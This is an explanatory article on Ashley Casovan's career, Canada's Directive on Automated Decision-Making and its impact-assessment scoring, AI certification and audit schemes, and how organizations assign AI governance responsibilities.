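# Ashley Casovan and the IAPP AI Governance Center

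## Who is Ashley Casovan, and what did the Canadian AI directive do?

Ashley Casovan is a Canadian technology policy specialist who has been the first managing director of the AI Governance Center at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) since October 2023. The IAPP is a nonprofit membership body, founded in 2000, that trains and certifies people who work on privacy. It opened the Center in 2023 to do similar work for AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and oversight that an organization or a state uses to control how AI is built and used. The Center does research, runs events and offers education. Before joining it, Casovan worked at a nonprofit, and before that she spent about a dozen years in Canadian government, where she directed the team behind the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Since April 2019, the Directive has set the rules for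 federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people.

### From Edmonton to the IAPP

Casovan grew up in Alberta, where people can be wary of government intervention, she told the IAPP for a 2023 profile. She studied political science and economics and worked on election campaigns, including Barack Obama's in 2008, where she noticed how differently a campaign runs when it has data, she recalled in The 311 Podcast's *Governing A.I. with Ashley Casovan*. At the city of Edmonton she built the open data portal, a public site for government datasets. She then joined the federal government to work on its equivalent, and found that departments could not release data they did not know they had. That led her into data policy. AI struck her as the same sort of problem, because the government wanted the results but lacked the rules needed to get them.

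Sources differ slightly on how long Casovan spent in Edmonton and in the federal government. *Ashley Casovan named executive director of Austin-based AI Global* (Roth, 2019) reports five years and over seven, while BetaKit's *Director of data and digital for the Government of Canada leaves* reports more than five and more than six. Both say she left the government in 2019, so she probably moved to Ottawa around 2012.

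Sources also differ on the title of her last federal post. A 2017 conference biography, FWD50's *Ashley Casovan*, describes her "new role" as Director of Data Architecture and Innovation at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and a second FWD50 listing places the job in the Secretariat's Chief Information Officer Branch. Roth used the same title two years later. But on the podcast, recorded while she was still in the job, Casovan introduced herself as Director of Data and Digital, the title that BetaKit, the IAPP and the Vector Institute (a Canadian AI research body) have used since. Both titles almost certainly refer to the same job, because the duties she listed on the podcast (enterprise data, AI policy, open source) match the projects in the 2017 biography. It is unclear whether the Secretariat renamed the post or Casovan preferred a plainer title.

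In August 2019 she became executive director of AI Global, later renamed the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that was developing a certification for AI systems. On 12 October 2023 the IAPP (2023) announced her appointment to speak publicly for it on AI governance and guide the Center's publications. Alongside these jobs she has been an adjunct professor at Carleton University and a member of the OECD's network of AI experts.

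### What the Directive requires

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the Canadian government, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. The Board's directives bind officials and affect only those private companies that sell to government. Jane Philpott, then president of the Treasury Board, launched the AI directive on 4 March 2019. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

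The directive covers the automation of administrative decisions, which are decisions that officials make under legal powers and that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a traveler to Canada and appointing someone to the public service. The directive also covers partial automation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists résumé screening, fraud scoring and summarizing a client's file for an officer as covered uses. A program that merely applies an age limit already fixed in regulation is out of scope because it replaces no one's judgment, and so is a chatbot that points people to web pages. Scope doesn't depend on the type of technology, so a simple set of hand-written rules can be covered when a sophisticated language model is not.

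The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are also exempt, though the Secretariat urges departments to follow as many of the rules as secrecy allows.

Within a department the duties fall on a named person, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that official must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and must publish the final results before the system goes into production. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test both the data and the model for unintended bias, and monitor outcomes once the system is running. It must also tell people how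 they can challenge a decision. All of this applies at every level. Other duties grow with the level:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | As Level II | At least two |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus published documentation of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published in general terms for common results | Given to the client with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
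| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

A department can meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Otherwise, it must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before launch.

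### How the assessment turns answers into duties

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. An earlier version had 51 and 34. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for the impact on people and 55 for the data. Impact and data make up nearly two thirds of the total, and the algorithm less than a tenth. The mitigation questions, on matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards, are worth up to 77 points.

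A department may deduct 15% from its raw risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a department plans a model that reads applications for a small-business grant and decides which to refuse. The department's answers earn 12 points for project, 9 for system, 9 for algorithm, 4 for decision, 30 for impact and 32 for data. The raw score is 96 out of 169, or 56.8%, which is Level III. The department has also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, so it deducts 15% from the raw score. That leaves 81.6 points, or 48.3%, which lowers the system to Level II. At that level, the department needs one expert reviewer, a plain-language notice in each service channel and an explanation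 with every refusal, and the model may refuse applicants with no official involved. If the department had earned only 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at Level III. An official would then have to make each final decision, the department would have to publish documentation about the system, and the deputy head would have to approve its use.

So one point on a self-completed form can determine whether a human makes the decision. The discount has limits, since a system with a raw score of 90% is still Level IV after the deduction. The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown is more awkward. It is prudent for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it means that ignorance lowers the score, at least until the department repeats the assessment just before launch, as the Secretariat tells it to.

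Casovan said on the podcast that the assessment score measures "the degree of impact", and that more senior people judge whether to go ahead with a system. She described the mitigation questions as something like bonus points. She said the aim was defensibility, meaning that a department should be able to explain how it reached an outcome.

### Was it the first, and who wrote it?

When the IAPP hired Casovan, it credited her with leading "the world's first national government policy for responsible AI". Its profile of her called the Directive the world's first AI policy, which is wrong because Canada already had a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), which announced the Directive's launch, cites that strategy among earlier investments. Roth claimed only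 that the Directive was Canada's first national policy on responsible AI use.

Casovan's version of the claim is the most careful. On the podcast, she said Canada was the first to use this kind of tool across a federal government. New York City had already done something similar, academics had been calling for such assessments, and European data protection law already required some. That narrower claim is plausible, but it comes from Casovan, organizations she has worked with, and news items about her change of job, and none of these sources compares the Directive with other countries' rules.

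There is better support for the claim that she led the work, provided "led" means directing a team. The 2017 conference biography already lists AI policy instruments among her projects. But the work had begun before she arrived. On the podcast, she said that when she took over, the team was just Michael Karlin, who had identified the issues and drafted a white paper on responsible AI in government. By her account, the team decided at that stage to focus regulation on automated decisions. The white paper, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, proposed seven principles for all later Treasury Board policy on AI. Casovan also named Noël Corriveau, a lawyer who worked on how the law would need to change. The Government of Canada's *Event Speakers* page lists him as the Secretariat's senior advisor on AI policy and implementation.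 She thanked Alex Benay, the chief information officer, for a kind of political cover, and attributed a good deal to luck.

The drafting was also unusually public. Casovan recalled that the team put everything for the impact assessment in Google Docs, in breach of government rules at the time, so that companies, academics, civil society groups and other governments could take part. At the Directive's launch, the Secretariat similarly described it as the product of open engagement with academia, industry and other governments. It is hard to tell from either account how much outside contributors changed.

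The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists a draft 1.0 from 2018, so one podcast page is wrong to date the drafting to 2021. The error may come from a later edition of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which is dated 2021 but gives 1 April 2019 as the date of effect.

### How it has worked

Departments were slow to publish assessments. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, written for the Secretariat, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found five published since the Directive took effect. They offered some reasonable but partial excuses: the rules covered only systems developed or procured after April 2020, the pandemic had pulled staff away, and some institutions may not have known about the Directive. The Secretariat could seek penalties for non-compliance but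 had taken no disciplinary action.

The same review found gaps in the Directive. It covered only external services, so departments could use AI to hire or assess their own staff without following it. They had to test data for bias but not the model. They had to give people a "meaningful explanation", which the Directive didn't define, and they could commission a peer review without publishing anything about it. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) addressed most of these gaps. From 25 April 2023, the Directive covered internal services such as hiring and security screening, required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, and set stricter requirements for bias testing and explanation. Departments had a year to bring existing systems into compliance.

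By August 2024, 22 assessments had been published, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Their quality was uneven, and Benoit Deshaies of the Secretariat told Kaye that IT departments had often filled in the early ones without colleagues who understood law or human rights. Kaye also warned that a numerical score can mislead when the people using it have too little guidance on what it means. It is hard to judge compliance from the total without knowing how many systems should have had an assessment. The public register of AI systems that the government now lists in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) might help, although many systems on such a register will make no administrative decisions.

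The best evidence that publishing the assessments does some good comes from a critic, Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia. They are his main public source on the software that sorts his clients' applications. In early 2024 the immigration department published, with one assessment, an analysis of how a work permit tool affected different groups. Tao and his colleagues had sought such analyses before with little luck. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorizes applicants, which is useful to a lawyer. But the disclosure went beyond the assessment itself, and Tao called it unheard of.

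The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system meets the rules and send it to the Secretariat before launch, with an annual public digest. It also proposed requiring departments to record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, extending the directive to agents of Parliament such as the auditor general, and listing unacceptable uses, including emotion recognition and policing based solely on a predicted crime score. The list, meant for a companion directive, would ban some uses outright, which the scoring system does not do. By contrast, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) dropped the duty to release government-owned source code, on the ground that no other federal software was still subject to it.

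Macdonald (2025), in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, reported that the review was complete and that the Secretariat had published its updates in June 2025. Some of the proposals were clearly adopted, because the current instructions for the assessment require departments to approve it as well as review it, and they refer to a second reporting duty under the same section number as the proposed compliance summary. It is less clear how many of the proposed bans were adopted.

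AIGS Canada, which campaigns on AI safety, raised a different objection during the consultation. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argued that the rules leave gaps for advanced AI, and called for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases modeled on those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, which a questionnaire about a benefits tool does not provide.

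Casovan had conceded part of this in 2023, when she told the IAPP that the policy was still sound and could serve as a framework for other countries, but that its drafters had not seen technologies like ChatGPT, which bring different harms and need different safeguards. Her view that the policy was sound holds up reasonably well for its design, since three rounds of amendment have kept the four levels and the published assessment. It is harder to defend for enforcement, where the Secretariat itself thought more was necessary. The government has done roughly what she suggested on generative AI. The Directive applies when an officer uses a chatbot to get a recommendation on a client's case, but not when the officer uses one to brainstorm or draft a document. The Secretariat issued a separate guide for those everyday uses in the fall of 2023.

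## What does Casovan say about standards, certification and audits of AI?

While she ran the Responsible AI Institute, Casovan was trying to create a certificate for AI systems that an outside body would award after checking a system against published criteria. At the IAPP she has written and spoken more about AI assurance, which includes any assessment, test or audit that gives other people grounds to trust claims about a system. Assurance can result in a certificate, but certificates cover quite different things and buyers often confuse them.

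### What a certificate covers

*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by Hadfield, Arai and colleagues to which Casovan contributed, defines certification as an independent body's statement that an organization, its staff, its systems or its products meet set requirements. A certificate for a system covers one product, usually in one use. A certificate for a management system covers how an organization runs its AI work, including its policies, roles and risk controls. The main international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for a person usually means they passed an exam, as with the IAPP's AIGP.

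Accreditation is a level above all of these. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) explains that an accreditation body assesses whether certifiers are competent to certify. The Council does this in Canada.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their résumés:

| Who or what passed | What the employer learns | What the employer still doesn't know |
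|---|---|---|
| The tool (system certificate) | The version that the certifier examined met set criteria for this use, perhaps including a bias test | Whether the next version would pass, and whether recruiters use the rankings sensibly |
| The vendor (management certificate) | The vendor has policies, named roles and risk controls for its AI work | Whether this tool treats applicants fairly |
| The employer's head of AI governance (personal certificate) | That person passed an exam | Anything about the tool or the vendor |
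| The certifier (accreditation) | A national body found the certifier competent | Whether the criteria were demanding enough |

An audit does not have to end in a certificate. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, as Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) note in *Going pro?*, a study of the assurance industry.

### The certificate Casovan tried to build

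The Institute, then called AI Global, announced the project on 1 December 2020 in *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Ethical and Responsible AI*. It was a joint effort with the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. Gillian Hadfield, who directed the Toronto institute, said in the release that the aim was "the first comprehensive, third-party accredited certification for AI systems." Casovan chaired the working group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI / Panelist*. The group's 2024 report names Craig Shank as chair, so she had presumably left that role by then.

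The Institute chose to certify particular uses of AI and leave whole companies to others. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, its director of partnerships, compared it to the Green Building Council, which rates buildings and not the firms that own them, in Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023). The first three certificates were to cover hiring decisions, lending and the detection of skin disease. Each assessment looked at six things:

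- explainability and interpretability
- data and system operations
- accountability
- consumer protection
- bias and fairness
- robustness

Assessors scored each of the 89 to 100 questions from 0 to 5 for maturity, then combined the scores into one for each of the six areas. The weights and required documents varied by industry, because a lending model and a skin scanner can cause different kinds of harm. Casovan told MIT Sloan Management Review that the framework was based on the OECD's AI principles and covered the data, the model and the context of use.

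A company could use the questions to check itself, or have the Institute or a partner evaluate the system and recommend fixes. Only a third route led to the formal mark, and for that the Institute planned to license the scheme to accredited certifiers such as the accounting firm EY. So the certifiers would have been accredited, while the scheme itself needed the Standards Council of Canada's approval as a set of requirements. The Institute blurred this distinction when it congratulated Casovan on an industry award. *Congratulations, Ashley Casovan, on being named AIConics Innovator of the Year* credits her with helping to move its certification "through the accreditation process".

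When the Responsible AI Institute announced new advisers, Casovan spoke of making it a "world-leading AI Certification authority". Seth Dobrin, who became the Institute's president in November 2022, hoped its assessments would become the "de facto standard" (Responsible AI Institute, 2022). The Institute had five full-time staff in 2023.

### Was it ever accredited?

The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022) announced a trial with the Council that May at ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution. EY assessed ATB's management of AI against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the Institute used its own scheme to assess one of ATB's systems.

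The system, Next Best Conversation, recommends topics for ATB staff to raise with customers. The Cybersecurity Law Report said the trial covered automated lending and that EY applied the Institute's scheme, but the Institute and the Council both describe it differently. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, the Institute first adapted its questions to the use, with help from subject experts. ATB then answered them and supplied documents, and a software company, FAIRLY AI, helped test controls that needed more expertise. The Institute then scored the evidence and gave the system a "provisional" certification.

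One system received a certificate, but it was provisional and came from the organization that wrote the criteria. The Standards Council of Canada noted that the Institute had no formal auditor and that trained assessors could improve the process next time. Some requirements did not fit a low-risk recommendation system, and the Institute removed or changed about five of its roughly 100 questions.

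Škopac's interviewer thought the Council would probably approve the scheme by summer 2023, but the Council's September 2024 report records no approval. It lists a full accreditation program for ISO/IEC 42001 as the next step. The half of the trial that Casovan's Institute had not designed did lead to accreditation. In September 2025, Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reported that MHM Advisory had become the first body the Council accredited to certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001.

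Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced on 12 October 2023 that Var Shankar, who had led its policy and delivery work, would succeed Casovan and that she would stay on the governing board. The Institute has since moved toward "badges". According to Responsible AI Institute, the chipmaker AMD earned one for its governance as an organization. This is a change from 2023, when the Institute offered no organizational certificate. In 2026 it also opened a lab that tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries. It is unclear how much of the original scheme the badges keep, or whether Casovan had any say in the change as a board member.

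The working group's own report partly explains why the mark was not widely adopted. Hadfield and colleagues say certifiers won't invest without demand, and demand was weak. Their main remedy was for government officials to decide what certificates are for, since a standards committee has no mandate to settle what society wants from AI, and for large public buyers to say in advance that they will favor certified systems. They also wanted certifiers to combine management and product certification, because a regulator can't learn enough about a specific high-risk tool from the quality of the process behind it.

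### Assurance under the EU AI Act

Casovan's fullest published treatment of assurance at the IAPP is an article with Güçlütürk, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, part of the IAPP's series on the European Union's main AI law. It dates from mid-2024, judging by its place in the IAPP's list of her contributions. They note that the Act never defines assurance, so they use the British government's definition, which is about measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. They place the Act's standards, conformity assessments and audits on one spectrum of oversight.

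They also distinguish assurance from compliance. Compliance means meeting the set rules, whereas assurance is a broader and deeper evaluation that builds confidence in a system's reliability and safety. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest, since the article also describes assurance under the Act as a way to check that systems meet specific obligations, which amounts to compliance.

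The distinction still matters for the hiring tool. Before putting a high-risk system on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, either by checking the system itself ("internal control") or by using an outside assessor (a "notified body"). Openlayer's *EU AI Act conformity assessment* (2026), a software vendor's guide, puts most employment systems under internal control. A vendor could therefore comply with the Act without any outsider examining the tool, and an employer who wanted an independent opinion would have to ask for one. Casovan gave similar advice while at the Institute, telling MIT Sloan Management Review that buyers should decide what evaluations, contract terms and ongoing monitoring they need from AI vendors.

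Her conference sessions have been more about who does the auditing. Werner's *BABL AI CEO Leads Panel on AI Auditing* (2024) says she moderated a June 2024 panel meant to introduce the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a new trade body. The speakers included the heads of two auditing firms, BABL AI and Eticas, so the panel leaned toward people who sell audits. In September 2025 she spoke in Boston with governance specialists from TELUS and Oracle. Their session, IAPP's *Auditing AI* (2025), covered what an AI audit is, who carries it out, and when a company should use internal or external auditors.

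### Brussels, November 2026

Casovan returned to the subject on a panel at the IAPP's Europe Congress in Brussels with Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Anahita Valakche of Microsoft. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* on 2 December 2026, Casovan wrote that they had discussed everything from standardized risk assessments to new rules for independent auditors. She wrote that the topic would have been less popular "just a few months ago" and was becoming "increasingly mature". The panel also distinguished catastrophic risk from the Act's high-risk category.

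Her evidence was partly the program. A year earlier, speakers had given general introductions to the AI Act, and now the program included a detailed session on EN 18286, a European standard for quality management. But the IAPP had run sessions on audits since at least 2024, and in June 2026 it held a half-day workshop in Dublin, *AI System Audits and Assurance* (2026). So interest had been building for more than a few months, and the newer development was a standard that companies could start to apply.

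CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The standard covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Tadema (2026), in *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have*, explains that EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both put requirements on an organization, but EN 18286 is meant to ensure that each high-risk product meets the Act. In EN 18286, risk means harm to people's health, safety or rights, whereas a company might be used to considering risks to itself. The provider must set out how it will show that each system complies, then keep evidence that can be traced to a decision and a responsible person.

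The hiring tool's vendor therefore has to define what the tool is for and how employers might misuse it, work out the risks to applicants, and only then choose its bias tests and human checks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a fairness policy aren't enough on their own. These requirements partly achieve the combination of management and product certification that the working group wanted.

Providers get the legal benefit of following EN 18286 only if the European Commission recognizes it as a harmonized standard. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching parts of the Act, unless they can show otherwise. CEN-CENELEC already calls the standard harmonized, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it as not harmonized when it passed its formal vote in June, and the August interview with Tadema still described recognition as a future step.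 An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption either.

Providers also have more time than they expected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening among those uses. AI built into regulated products such as machinery and toys has until 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Casovan wrote that the deadline was nearing when it was exactly a year away.

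The US debate is mostly about the companies that build the most advanced models. Casovan mentioned calls for auditors embedded in those companies and bills that would rely on independent verifiers. An earlier California proposal, SB 813, would have the state's attorney general certify private bodies to assess AI, as Groves and colleagues describe. At the federal level, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it was still a discussion draft in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Voluntary commitments have moved faster. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An employer would learn little about a résumé-ranking tool from any of these measures.

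### Objections to audits and certificates

Many people doubt that AI standards are mature enough to certify against. Hadfield and colleagues concede much of this. Systems change after release, their outputs are probabilistic, and a vendor may build on a model whose training data it has never seen. The Canadian trial had more basic problems. Participants had to debate what "bias" and even "organization" meant, and EY and ATB struggled to confirm that they had found every AI model ATB used.

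The working group replied that certification should start anyway. Certifiers could rely on process reviews, impact assessments and continued surveillance while researchers developed better tests. The group expected the first certificates to be incomplete but still to improve practice. Casovan contributed to the report, so this is probably close to her view, though the report cautions that it reflects a group discussion. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* similarly argues that auditors can do useful work before the standards are finished, though auditors have an interest in that conclusion. The group's argument is stronger for management certificates than for system certificates, because an employer wants to know whether the tool is fair, and a careful process is only indirect evidence of that.

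Groves and colleagues call an auditor "third-party" only if it has no contract with the organization under review, and "second-party" if that organization hires it. By that test, much of what the industry sells as independent is second-party work. The Institute's own trial is an awkward example because ATB was a paying member and the Institute had helped it build its responsible AI practice before certifying its system. Cathy Cobey of EY, which assessed the other half, sat on the Institute's advisory board. An outsider would have reason to ask whether anyone adjusted a score, though none of this shows that anyone did, and the Institute did not coach ATB during the assessment.

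The usual way to protect auditors' independence is to separate advice from auditing and have an accreditation body check the auditors. A government could also appoint the auditor, as Groves and colleagues say happens in some other fields. Accreditation is a reasonable safeguard, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so I think government appointment would do more for independence.

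 Casovan's December column calls for people to perform independent audits and evaluations, without addressing who should pay for them.

A certificate may also reassure people without making anyone safer. It does little for a rejected job applicant, for example, if nobody has checked what happens to applicants. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack measures of success, reports to outsiders and serious involvement of the people affected. Several practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues felt that standards can narrow an audit, and the study concludes that certifying auditors is no "silver bullet".

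Defenders can point to the long record of outside testing in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and to one modest result from Canada. ATB completed the government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment before and after the work on ISO/IEC 42001, and its score for risk mitigation went up. But ATB was a single, well-prepared company with expert help, and the score measures safeguards rather than harm to customers. Casovan was also cautious when MIT Sloan Management Review asked her whether mature responsible AI programs minimize failures. She strongly agreed in theory, but said that without an agreed definition or standard, the answer should really be "It depends."

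## How does Casovan think organizations should govern the AI they use?

Most of Casovan's advice to organizations concerns work they should do themselves before an audit. She summarized it in spring 2026, when AdExchanger, a trade publication for digital advertising, asked her what good AI governance looks like for its article *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*. She said an organization should find out where it uses AI, define its policies and standards, and give some body real responsibility for decisions. It should also work out how each use affects people, add technical and data safeguards suited to those effects, and meet its legal duties wherever it operates. The advice suits deployers, which are organizations that use an AI system, whether or not they built it.

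### Six steps and one software update

Casovan's example for the first step was a system update that leaves a company with an AI chatbot it didn't have the day before. Suppose a home internet provider's customer service software updates overnight, and by morning an AI agent is answering customers. The agent can explain bills, grant credits and suspend accounts for non-payment.

The company first has to notice the agent. Nobody bought it, so the purchasing department has no record of it, and it isn't on last year's list of AI systems. Gu observes in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that AI more often enters a company through a practical request, such as a legal team wanting to review contracts faster, than through a well-designed governance process. In this case, nobody made a request. The company needs someone to read its vendors' release notes, or a contract that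 requires vendors to announce new AI features before switching them on.

The next step is to write rules. Casovan described policy work as turning high-level principles into concrete limits on how people may use AI. For example, the principle "treat customers fairly" might become a rule that the agent can grant credits of up to $50 but can't suspend anyone. The company also needs a body with the authority to enforce the rules, settle disputes and switch the agent off. The customer service manager may like the shorter queues, for instance, while the security team dislikes how many records the agent can read.

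In discussing the fourth step, Casovan warned against relying on the risk categories in a checklist. A checklist might rate a billing chatbot as low risk, but a customer who has fallen behind on payments may need the connection for work or medical appointments. Casovan had seen something similar in government, where officials wanted to tell Indigenous people about benefits they were entitled to. The aim was good, but the history made questions about what data to collect and how to sort people into groups sensitive.

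The provider should choose safeguards that address the harms. It could remove the agent's power to suspend accounts, send requests for hardship relief to a person, restrict the records the agent can read, and test the agent on old customer messages. Finally, the provider checks whether the law requires it to tell customers about the agent or give them a way to challenge the agent's actions. Casovan pays particular attention to California and expects its rules on automated decisions to influence other states.

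A company that followed the six steps in this order might run the agent for weeks before learning that it had to disclose the agent. Canada's Directive requires departments to consult lawyers from the concept stage, so Casovan presumably meant the steps more as a list of parts than as a timetable.

The list also lacks an explicit step for monitoring the system after launch, which matters because the vendor will update the agent again. Casovan had included one in her answers to an MIT Sloan Management Review panel in 2022 and 2023. Her list then was shorter. She advised organizations to understand the possible harm, choose ways to reduce it, and set up oversight that continues throughout the system's life. Because that earlier list started with systems an organization was "seeking to deploy", it wouldn't have covered the overnight update, so a company would do well to use both lists.

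### Who should own AI governance?

"There isn't a consistent model yet," Casovan told AdExchanger. Some organizations add AI governance to their privacy staff's existing work. In others, the job has changed so much that one person works almost entirely on AI and someone else has taken over privacy. Security and data governance specialists also do some of the work. Companies have begun asking accountants and internal auditors to review AI systems too, which raises the question of how to train them. In April 2025, Casovan said on Kevin Werbach's podcast, *The Road to Accountable AI*, that privacy, data protection and AI governance are converging, and that people in the field need to combine technical, policy and risk expertise.

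The most detailed evidence on how organizations divide AI governance work is the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, published in 2025 with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The IAPP included 25 questions on AI governance in its annual survey in spring 2024, and more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded. Seven companies also provided case studies of their own programs. Casovan is one of four listed contributors. Two of the others, Richard Sentinella of the IAPP and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI, signed the executive summary, so the conclusions should not be attributed to her alone.

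Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of respondents' organizations, legal and compliance teams at another 22%, IT at 17%, data governance at 10%, and ethics and compliance at 6%. Sentinella and colleagues also write that half of AI governance professionals typically sit in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The shares for those teams add up to 50%, so the figure is probably a share of organizations, not of professionals.

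Three arrangements recur, and each would handle the internet provider's new agent differently:

| Arrangement | What would help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The privacy team takes on AI | It already reviews new uses of customer data and can add AI questions to its forms | It may check which records the agent reads but miss that the agent gives wrong answers |
| A separate AI governance team | It can hire people who know how to test the agent, and has no other job to do first | Customer service may not tell it about the update, or may ignore its advice |
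| A committee from several teams | Customer service, legal, security and IT can agree on limits together | The agent may run for weeks before the next meeting, and no member may feel responsible |

IBM took the first route and gave responsible AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which extended the tool it had built for tracking privacy assessments and eventually became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At the staffing company Randstad, the legal and data protection department was the first to spot the legal implications of more advanced AI, in 2018. The program moved further toward privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left, which suggests that staffing changes sometimes determine who owns AI governance.

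The IAPP concludes that privacy teams, along with ethics and compliance teams, are probably the better choice to lead AI governance. Its main evidence is how confident respondents were that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act. Where privacy led, 67% were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 74% where ethics and compliance led, 36% where IT led, and 52% overall. This is weak support, because confidence doesn't show that an organization can comply, and some respondents were presumably rating their own team. Company size may also explain part of the gap. Organizations where ethics and compliance led had about 43,000 employees on average, against about 25,000 for the whole sample, and larger organizations tended to be more confident.

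Very few organizations had a stand-alone AI governance department. Mastercard comes close. In 2022, it brought together its privacy and data strategy teams in a central AI governance program after they had cooperated for almost five years. The core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. Cohere, which builds AI models, has a Responsible Machine Learning team whose members also come from product and safety work, so that feedback goes in both directions.

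A separate team risks becoming isolated, as two other guests on Werbach's podcast pointed out. Ravit Dotan argued that companies have moved AI ethics into separate teams without power or resources. Trey Causey argued that such teams struggle because people notice their failures but not the harms they prevent. Casovan had described a related problem to MIT Sloan Management Review. She said some executives who run responsible AI programs have no oversight of the AI their organization deploys, and end up writing generic requirements that leave the people building it with unanswered questions. She had also met people with the opposite outlook, who think statistical tests or good data will solve everything.

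Casovan's "ideal scenario" was for responsibility to be shared through a governance board representing the business, technologists, policy, legal and others. In the IAPP survey, 39% of organizations had a committee that dealt with AI, alone or among other topics. Organizations with a committee were less likely to report an unclear mandate or a board that didn't understand AI. But committees were much more common where AI governance teams were large or growing, so staff and money may explain some of the difference.

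Casovan has argued fairly consistently that a body governing an organization's AI needs real power. She strongly agreed with the panel's statement that responsible AI belongs on top management's agenda. She was more hesitant about tying it to corporate social responsibility, because she had seen many companies where that function had little influence on decisions.

The companies in the case studies mostly combine the arrangements. Mastercard's core team screens AI projects and sends potentially high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. At Boston Consulting Group, specialists from several teams record risks and fixes in one in-house tool, and a council of senior executives reviews the high-risk cases. Combining the arrangements seems the most sensible way to carry out Casovan's third step, since a small team can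 look at every project and a senior group can make the hard decisions.

Neither group would necessarily notice the internet provider's update. TELUS, the Canadian telecommunications company, handles this better. Its executives appoint "data stewards" in every part of the business. The stewards get special training and help their colleagues submit AI impact assessments. A steward in customer service would probably notice a new AI agent the day it went into use.

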